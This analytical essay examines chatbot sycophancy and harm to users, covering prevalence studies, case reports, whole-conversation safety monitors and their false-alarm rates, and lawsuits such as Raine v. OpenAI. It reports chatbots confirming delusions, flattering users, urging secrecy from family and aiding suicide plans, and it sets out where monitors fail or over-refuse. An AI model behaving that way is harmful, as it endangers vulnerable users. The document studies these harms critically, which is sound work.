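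The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example where Claude confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

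In most of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Much as in Owen's case, the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it and the user built on it, though Claude rarely invented facts outright.

The study counted conversations, so these rates don't show how many people were affected. Suppose that each user had ten conversations that week. The 0.048% would then involve about 0.5% of users if each affected user had one such conversation, but only about 0.05% if each had ten. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one, and the headline rates depend on distinguishing the two.

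The study probably misses many cases in which harm builds up slowly. It examined each conversation separately, so if Owen had opened a new chat every evening, his case would have appeared as roughly thirty pleasant conversations about a motor. It also could detect regret only if the user expressed it to Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at how risk changed over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They don't attribute the rise to any one cause. New models came out at about that time, but people may also have begun to confide more in the chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

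OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in October 2025, about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

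Such rare conditions are hard to count, as OpenAI notes. If 7 users in 10,000 have signs of psychosis, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest will flag about 6 users who have the signs and 10 who don't. Counting the flags would then give an estimate more than twice the true rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

A larger problem is that the figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of these cases ChatGPT caused. Some people have psychotic episodes whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will write about it in their chats. If 0.07% of similar people would show the same signs in a week without ChatGPT, ChatGPT has added nothing. If only 0.06% would, it accounts for 80,000 people.

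OpenAI could find out more than any university by randomly giving some users a less flattering model and others the usual one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.07% and 0.08%, it would need about 1.2 million people in each group, a small fraction of its users.

The announcement also says that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many users were better off.

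### People who came to harm

The logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 users show severe cases in detail. All 19 contain delusional thinking because the researchers excluded logs without signs of it, so this isn't a finding about chatbots. This is an example of selection bias, which occurs when the way people get into a sample is related to what the study measures. Similarly, finding that 80% of drivers in car crashes had the radio on would mean little without knowing what share of drivers who got home safely also had it on.

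The figures for sycophancy have the same weakness. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. However, it counts summarizing what the user has just said as a sign, and 36% of the chatbots' messages contained such a summary. Without logs from contented users for comparison, there is no way to tell whether 80% is unusual.

In the logs, conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The message may have kept users talking, or users may become romantic in conversations that would have been long anyway.

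A language model labelled most of the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the human majority 78% of the time. For the most serious categories, two researchers checked every flagged message by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts, a third and 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 16.7% is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. JCOTS repeats only the higher figure.

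The logs still establish that such conversations take place, and journalists confirmed some of the events the users described. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. But the logs can't show how often such harm occurs or whether it would have occurred without the chatbot.

Doctors have described individual patients too. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) reports on a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began to use ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to deeply personal questions. Over eight weeks, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that his method for predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians before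 he entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

The case resembles Owen's, and it is harder to dismiss than a case where the patient was already ill. But a first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties, and mania makes people talkative, sleepless and full of plans. The early stages of an episode could have caused the heavy use. The conversations might then have shaped the delusion, or made it worse, without starting the illness.

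The same doubt applies to groups of patients. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. Chatbots may be triggering new illness, or people who are just becoming ill may be turning to chatbots before seeing a doctor. It would help to know what share of the centre's other patients with psychosis were also having a first episode. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part, and JCOTS cites more than 50 cases of psychological crisis documented by *The New York Times*. These cases are too many to ignore, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many similar crises went unreported and how many had little to do with the chatbot.

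### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that chatbots help people comes from studies of therapy chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with one than others did on a waiting list. The trials of harm have not produced a randomised result about clinical symptoms. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make almost any treatment look good. JCOTS summarises another study in which symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved after two months with a therapy chatbot, but the benefit was negligible after three.

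The evidence that ordinary chatbots benefit users has much the same faults as the evidence of harm. JCOTS lists studies that found less loneliness, depression or anxiety, but most were small and lasted only days or weeks. Users also say that chatbots help them reflect and practise difficult conversations. In one study, people judged AI-written replies more compassionate than replies from human experts. But Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them, so a preference for the replies is weak evidence that they help.

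In the British trial, a warm chatbot improved people's mood more than a cold one did immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. The group that discussed politics with a chatbot for a month had better emotional health afterwards than people who had talked to it once, though Kirk and colleagues caution that this comparison was not randomised.

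The risk also depends on the type of chatbot. In tests with adolescent mental health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots, according to JCOTS. Chatbots can benefit most users and still severely harm a few. If they slightly cheered up a million lonely people and drove a hundred others into psychosis, a trial would still show a small average benefit.

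### Which links are established

JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that there is still little evidence that design features cause emotional harm in the population at large. It attributes this to how new chatbots are and how many psychological and social factors are involved. It still recommends legislation, because it considers the individual harms serious enough and because social media policy came late while evidence accumulated.

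Its reading of the evidence seems right, with one qualification. The British trial provides causal evidence from a representative sample that warmth, a design feature, increases attachment. But attachment isn't an injury, and the trial found no effect of warmth on health. The trials and logs also mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the commission warns that older findings may not hold for newer versions.

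The chain from a flattering reply to a breakdown therefore has links of very different strength:

| Link | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery makes a user surer of being right and less willing to make amends | Experiment (Cheng and colleagues) | One short exchange, stated intentions |
| Weeks with a warm chatbot increase attachment | Experiment (Kirk and colleagues) | No detectable effect on health |
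| Heavy use makes people lonelier and less sociable | Correlation (Fang and colleagues) | Lonely people may chat more |
| Repeated confirmation strengthens a false belief | Correlation, in conversation records (Sharma and colleagues) | No comparison with users whom the chatbot corrected |
| Long use leads to psychosis or suicide | Case reports (Østergaard; Moore and colleagues) | The illness may have come first |

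None of these studies isolates cases in which every reply was acceptable. Sharma and colleagues' severe category includes replies that confirm a delusion, which a careful reader would reject, and the 19 logs contain both acceptable and unacceptable replies. The evidence that acceptable replies alone can cause harm still comes from the simulation in which the user hears only true facts.

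## Can a company detect the pattern?

A per-reply check can't detect a pure case, however accurate it is, because it should approve acceptable replies and a pure case contains only those. Lowering the threshold for flagging a reply doesn't help. Suppose another engineer, Maya, gets the same reply Owen got on day 17, which said the consequences would be enormous if the readings held up. She borrows a better meter the next morning. A check that uses only the reply must give it the same score in both conversations, so it flags both or neither.

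Including the earlier messages in the check would help in a context case, but every reply in a pure case would still pass. To detect a pure case, a company has to assess the replies together, for instance by asking whether the chatbot has mentioned any evidence against the motor in five weeks.

### A monitor that chooses how to intervene

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) describe a whole-conversation check called TrajSafe in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. It is a small language model that runs alongside the chatbot. At each turn:

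1. The user sends a message.
2. The monitor takes in that message and the conversation so far, including its own earlier advice. It has no information about what the user is really after.
3. It either passes or writes an instruction for the chatbot. It has twelve possible actions in five families: engage normally, probe the user's intent, shape the reply, divert to a safer goal, or refuse outright.
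4. The chatbot replies with the instruction in its context.

The researchers first trained the monitor on example dialogues, where they replaced many interventions with randomly chosen ones so that it would also learn the rare kinds. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the monitor tried several interventions at the same point in a conversation and the researchers scored how each version turned out. The reward was

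*R* = ½(1 − *h*) + ½*s*

where *h* is a harmfulness score that another classifier gives the final conversation, and *s* measures restraint. With a harmless user, *s* is 1 if the monitor stays silent and at most 0.3 if it doesn't. With a malicious user, *s* is 0 for silence, 1 for one or two interventions, and 0.3 lower for each further one. So if the monitor interrupts a harmless ten-turn conversation twice, *s* is 0.3 × 8/10 = 0.24, and the reward drops from 1 to 0.62 even though nothing bad happened.

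Guo and colleagues tested it on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios, with a language model playing the user:

| Chatbot | Conversations with harmful help, without → with the monitor | Benign conversations with a needless refusal, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 9.9% | 8.9% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% → 0.8% | 21.2% → 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% → 0.8% | 12.3% → 15.1% |

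On the Llama model, the most protective ordinary filter also had the full history, but it still left 29.5% of the malicious conversations harmful and led to needless refusals in 55.5% of the benign ones. TrajSafe increased the time per turn by about a third.

These are good results against people who want help with something forbidden, but Owen's goal is benign. A classifier for forbidden content would presumably give his conversation a low *h*, so this reward would train the monitor not to intervene. The set of actions would suit him better than the training does, because it includes probes. A probe such as "Has anyone checked this with a second meter?" would have been useful on day 2.

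### A running risk score

Mishra and colleagues, whose definition of accumulated risk appeared earlier, also built a detector for it. After each turn it updates three signals:

- Drift is the distance in meaning between the user's opening purpose and a summary of the conversation now.
- Accumulation measures how much the chatbot has revealed about particular people, organisations and places. Sensitive facts weigh more, and the score climbs faster as a profile nears completion.
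- Compliance measures whether refusals have become rarer over the last six turns or so.

The simplest version, which adds the signals with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, hardly works. On the researchers' own benchmark, it scored a harmful session above a harmless one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would have had to flag two thirds of the harmless sessions to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

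They then trained a small neural network to combine the signals with five other features, such as the length of the reply. It carries an internal state from turn to turn and updates its risk estimate each time. The training sessions were artificial, and all had eight user turns so that the network could not use session length to identify the harmful ones, which had harmless counterparts on matching topics. The network ranked 99% of pairs correctly with the original wording but only 83% after another model had paraphrased it, which suggests that the network had partly memorised the templates. A version that the researchers discouraged from encoding the type of attack ranked 92% correctly with either wording. On types of attack missing from its training, it averaged about 65% and did worse than guessing on one of the five.

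The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. In one test, one version flagged all of the ordinary conversations at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. When the researchers applied a threshold from the artificial data to attacks written by people, the network flagged only 1.8% of the ordinary conversations but caught only 20.7% of the attacks. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have had to flag about 16% of the ordinary conversations.

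All three signals could stay flat for Owen. He begins and ends with a motor, the chatbot reveals nothing confidential, and refusals can't become rarer if there were none at the start. Mishra and colleagues sketch a variant for tutoring, where drift would measure how far a student moves from asking for hints to requesting full answers. This is much closer to ordinary use, but they present it as a hypothesis to test.

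### Forecasting a failure

Another approach tries to predict a violation before it happens. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained a model on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. After each turn, the model estimates the probability that the first violation will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It flagged 88.3% of failures in advance, by 2.41 turns on average, and raised false alarms on 12.3% of harmless conversations. In dialogues of eight turns or more, it caught 93.2% of failures, but the false alarm rate rose to 19.3%, which is discouraging for monitoring chats of several hundred turns.

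A forecaster like this could help in a mixed case by raising an alarm shortly before the message about lithium. In a pure case there are no violations, so the forecaster would be correct to predict none every evening until Owen resigns.

In experiments by Salmani and Lewis, safe replies became rarer over long adversarial chats. After depth 30 or 40, their classifier rated the simulated attacker's messages as safer than before, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. A monitor that checked only the user's latest message would have shown the conversation improving. The researchers advise caution here, because the classifier may have missed indirect wording, and they tested only three open models on two prompts.

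### From attackers to ordinary users

None of these error rates can simply be carried over to people like Owen, since they all come from tests built around attacks.

Some newer tests simulate ordinary users. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user grows dependent in three stages. The user first defers to the chatbot on minor matters, then says it gives better guidance than the people in their life and asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally finds it hard to decide anything without it. In a control version, the user shows none of these signs, so the test can distinguish a chatbot that encourages dependence from one that is friendly to everybody. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tests whether a chatbot in a long supportive conversation gradually starts giving too much reassurance or acting like a clinician. *MHSafeEval* (2026) searches for the worst counselling conversation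 it can produce for each kind of harm, which is a good way to find faults but can't show how common they are.

A monitor may also need information about the user, because a transcript that harms Owen might not harm Maya. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the same intent could be fairly benign in one simulated user and increase the risk in another.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) states that distress or dependence in simulated users doesn't establish that people would experience either. Simulation is better suited to questions about the chatbot. The paper suggests asking whether a system gradually becomes more certain about something unresolved, or repeatedly leaves out relevant alternatives. Those questions suit Owen's transcript. For evidence about people, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on real participants' chats with AI companions. Some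 came to depend on the chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly supported them, and one was sad to be confiding in an AI because they had no one else.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 90 of the 2,088 flagged conversations are harmful, or about 4%.

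The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions. The second and third rows use error rates from the attack tests only for illustration.

| Harmful conversations | Caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88.3% (Lin and colleagues) | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.7% (Mishra and colleagues) | 1.8% | 1.1% |
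| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 0.45% |

Heavy users would get most of the false alarms. If a harmless user opens a new chat on thirty evenings and each chat has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

A second check on the flagged conversations would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so two thirds of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two classifiers that read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers might be more independent, but a company would need roughly 22,000 of them working full time. This assumes 100 million conversations a day, which would produce about 2.1 million alarms, and five minutes to review each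 alarm.

### What to do with an alarm

If 24 alarms in 25 are false, the first response must do little damage when it's wrong. Suggesting a second meter takes Maya a few seconds. Locking her account, or telling her husband that she may be delusional, could do more harm than the chatbot. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a question about intent, then asking for extra confirmations, then switching to a more cautious model, and only then ending the session.

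Even a mild response can make a chatbot perform worse. Guo and colleagues found that their monitor slightly reduced accuracy on law and medicine exam questions, where it treated a hypothetical patient as a real one and advised seeing a specialist. A monitor for false beliefs would make similar mistakes with novelists, people who study conspiracy theories, and occasionally inventors whose claims are correct.

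Protecting privacy is harder. Guo and colleagues tested their monitor only within single sessions. To catch Owen across separate chats, the company would have to analyse weeks of messages about his work, his sleep and his wife. It could perhaps delete the text and store only a running state, which is possible in principle because the network that Mishra and colleagues trained carries just 128 numbers from one turn to the next. But those numbers could still reveal something about Owen's mental health, and reviewers would have nothing to read when the monitor flagged him. If the company keeps the text, then in the example above reviewers would read 1,998 people's harmless private conversations to find 90 harmful ones.

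### What the companies' own rules ask for

To check whole conversations, a company needs rules about them, and the leading companies now have some. In October 2025, OpenAI added several to its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says the model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. The company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment to optimise for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

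The rules for teenagers are stricter. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for promoting offline relationships. In August 2026 the company summarised its updated standard for under-18s, which bars ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or suggesting that it has feelings or consciousness.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). It says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it, but should also care that they have other support in their life.

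These rules don't fully cover Owen. OpenAI's rule on ungrounded beliefs is tied to distress, and he is cheerful for most of the five weeks. Anthropic's test fits him better because he probably wouldn't endorse those evenings now, but on day 20 he would have endorsed all of them.

Neither document guarantees what a chatbot will do. The *Model Spec* says that OpenAI's production models don't yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its ideals. But a company that forbids its model to encourage dependence has adopted a standard that it can't check by looking at single replies. This may matter when a court asks whether the company was careless not to monitor the model.

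### Safeguards in use

The simplest safeguard is a reminder to take a break. ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, includes reminders that may suggest a pause and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool. With such a reminder, Owen might have gone to bed earlier, but it would have done nothing about the motor.

Parental controls date from September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive notifications in some high-risk situations, which since August 2026 have included signs of an eating disorder. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested these protections with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from the AI industry. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm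 or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

The institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, OpenAI already runs something like a whole-conversation check, which can catch harm that builds up over many replies and that a per-reply check would miss. But it can miss a single alarming message from someone new, so a company needs both kinds of check.

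Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts in 450 prompts would be a detection rate only if all 450 prompts warranted an alert.

ChatGPT also refers users in crisis to hotlines and other help. After the August launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals its testers considered warranted. Adults' accounts didn't switch to the teenage version either, even when the testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

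For adults, OpenAI introduced an optional feature in May 2026 that lets a user name one person to notify about a possible serious risk of self-harm. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*, when an automated system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and encourages the user to reach out to them first. Trained reviewers assess the case before any notification is sent, and the notification gives only the general reason, without any of the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* sets a target of less than an hour for the review, and OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

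This is a sensible design for a problem with so many false alarms, because a person checks each alarm before the intrusive step of notifying the contact, who learns very little if the alarm is wrong. But it protects only people who have set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. It also covers only self-harm, so even if Owen had named his wife as his contact in May, she would not have been alerted on day 34, when the chatbot wrote his resignation letter.

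## What do the lawsuits allege, and do they fit the description?

Most of the complaints describe mixed rather than pure cases, because they quote some replies that a moderator would reject on their own, such as help with planning a suicide. If a jury finds for one of the families, it may do so because of the ten worst replies, and nobody could then infer much from the verdict about the thousands of others.

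But the complaints also describe the weeks or months before those replies, when the conversations often looked much like Owen's. The more of the harm that happened during that time, the better a case fits the description.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for about ten months before he died by suicide in February 2024. He mostly talked to a character modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he withdrew from his family and friends, that characters had sexual conversations with him, and that one of them discussed suicide with him without discouraging it.

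In the last exchange, he told the character that he could come home to it, and it asked him to do so. A moderator who saw only that reply would approve it, not knowing that by coming home he meant dying. If the case rested on that reply alone, it would be one where the harm depends on context. The case as a whole is mixed because it also involves sexual messages to a child, which are unacceptable in any context. Character.AI said publicly that the user had edited some replies himself to make them explicit. In court, it argued that the right to free speech protects what its chatbots produce.

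A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, including wrongful death and unfair trade practices, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She was willing to treat the app as a product but not yet willing to treat its output as protected speech, and she kept Google in the case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, so the case can't establish whether any of the chatbot's replies caused harm, or which ones.

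### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, describes his conversations with ChatGPT from September 2024 onward.

Adam's conversations with ChatGPT began with geometry, chemistry and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and empty, and asked which philosophy matched his view that life has no meaning. ChatGPT named absurdism and existential nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. The answer was correct and the question was reasonable. In December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed his anxiety. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out. A therapist might begin that way but would be unlikely to stop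 there, and the reply already looks worse to someone who has read the earlier messages.

The parents allege that from January ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, and that it later advised him not to confide in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. (The complaint gives conflicting dates for that offer, five days before his death in one place and the day before in another.) Each of these replies breaks a rule on its own, so the case is mixed, though it might have seemed a pure case in November and a context case in December.

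In their complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system analysed every message as it came in and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. Adam's use rose about as fast, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, so on these rough figures the flagged share stayed at around 1%. A monitor that counted flags per user would have shown an eightfold increase that one tracking only the share would have missed.

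The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, showed his preparations but scored 0% for self-harm. His parents argue that a system with access to his history would easily have detected the risk in that picture, because he had told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in the previous three weeks. They also allege that OpenAI already had the technology to analyse whole conversations and did not use it to stop any of his. OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute that allegation.

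Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, the model Adam used, almost entirely with single questions before releasing it. The firm infers this from figures in OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5. GPT-4o gave safe answers about self-harm instructions 100% of the time when a test consisted of one harmful question, but 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. The multi-turn test may also have been harder in other ways, so the number of turns may not explain the whole drop.

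OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company mainly argued that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using it, and that a full reading of the chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death. The complaint partly supports the second argument, since it quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

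The hundred referrals are harder to interpret. If each reply is judged separately, as OpenAI does, they show that the safeguard often worked. But the parents say ChatGPT sometimes added a referral and then continued the conversation. If so, the referrals would also show that the danger was apparent a hundred times. The parents' own count is similarly weak evidence, because the 1,275 times they say ChatGPT mentioned suicide, six times as often as Adam did, could include replies that gave him the number of a suicide hotline.

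The Raines claim strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and negligence. Both claims cover the product's design and a failure to warn. They also allege that California's unfair competition law was broken. They bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival claim, which is the claim Adam could have brought had he lived. The case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco described below.

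### Two lawsuits over the same conversations

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025. He had talked to GPT-4o for hundreds of hours over several months. His mental health had been declining since 2018, and his estate's lawyers acknowledge a history of heavy drinking and suicidal behaviour.

According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him. Hagens Berman, which represents his estate, quotes a reply about a thousand people walking down a street. In the reply, 998 of them never look up, one sees only plastic and wires, and the last, Soelberg, recognises the surveillance and its link to a divine instruction. The estate also alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and had computer chips in his brain.

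OpenAI's thirteen filter categories would probably let the street reply through, because it contains no threat and no mention of self-harm. But a human moderator would reject the reply about the chips at a glance, so this case only partly fits the description. OpenAI could point out that the rule these replies most clearly break, against affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to mental distress, entered its *Model Spec* in October 2025, two months after the deaths. That defence is weaker because nobody needed a written rule to know that the reply about the chips was wrong.

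The conversations have led to two lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court in December 2025, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. Both make claims like the Raines', but the first concerns a woman who, as far as the allegations go, never took part in the chats. In April 2026, the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the second case or pause it until the state courts had dealt with the first. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he thought the outcomes could differ, partly because a company may have known of a risk that users would harm themselves but not of a risk to others, or the reverse. Hagens Berman lists this ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread, because the judge did not decide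 how strong the claims were.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued in a federal court in California in March 2026, claiming faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. He alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious, that the two were in love, and that Jonathan had to fight a war to free it. The father also alleges that Gemini described him as a foreign intelligence asset, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*.

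The complaint divides this history into a long build-up and a final four days, in which Gavalas scouted the site of a possible attack and Gemini then encouraged him to die. CBS News quotes late replies in which Gemini presented death as a way for him to join it. A self-harm filter ought to catch such replies without any history, so the case fits the description only in part. Much of the build-up would also fail moderation, because a moderator would not need context to object to a chatbot assigning a user a mission.

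Google's defence resembles OpenAI's. Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and adds that AI models "are not perfect". Reminding a man that he is talking to an AI may do little if he believes the AI is conscious and imprisoned. As of April 2026, Google had not filed an answer or a motion, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), and no later ruling has come to light.

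Google faces a newer case over a user who survived. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl say she came across Gemini in a search on her school laptop in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. They allege that it diagnosed her with a series of severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. This too is a mixed case. It differs from the others because the girl did not go looking for a chatbot and her school supplied the device.

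### Habib v. OpenAI

The case most similar to Owen's is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father, Charbel Habib, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. He alleges that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and raised existential ideas Mathias had not asked about.

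Mathias's father objects to the repetition of themes. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. His father thinks ChatGPT made Mathias believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

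No moderator would reject a reply for containing the word "flourishing", and 32 uses in three sessions would be about normal for a student preparing an essay on Aristotle. The count is evidence that the theme kept returning, but not that it was harmful. The painting is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the vocabulary of the chats had entered Mathias's own thinking, with a bleak conclusion that Aristotle did not draw. It matters a great deal whether ChatGPT supplied that conclusion or Mathias reached it alone.

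The later allegations make the case a less clear example of acceptable replies adding up to harm. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and it described the philosopher Seneca as having died in "classic Stoic fashion". In April he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT helped.

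A remark about Seneca's death would be fine in a history lesson, and instructions for scheduling a post would usually be harmless, but neither is an acceptable reply to a boy who has said what Mathias had said. As alleged, this is a context case that began as something close to a pure one. It would become mixed if ChatGPT responded encouragingly to his question about killing himself.

His lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI can't use the argument about earlier risk factors that it makes in the Raine case. But there could still be causes that neither his family nor the police knew about, since teenagers sometimes hide despair well. The suit is one of three that the lawyers announced together, with claims including product liability, negligence,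 wrongful death, invasion of privacy and deliberate encouragement of suicide.

### The cases without the worst replies

Suppose a judge struck out every quoted reply that a moderator would reject on its own. The families would still have something to argue about, but not equally much in each case:

| Case | Kind | What the judge would strike out | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Mixed | Sexual replies; discussion of suicide | Ten months of growing attachment; the invitation to come home |
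| Raine | Mixed | Help with methods and a farewell letter | Early validation; the user's reports of four attempts; the flags |
| Soelberg (both suits) | Mixed | Confirmation of plots and implants | Flattery of his powers of observation; memory that carried themes between chats |
| Gavalas | Mixed | Missions; encouragement to die | Affectionate conversation over two months |
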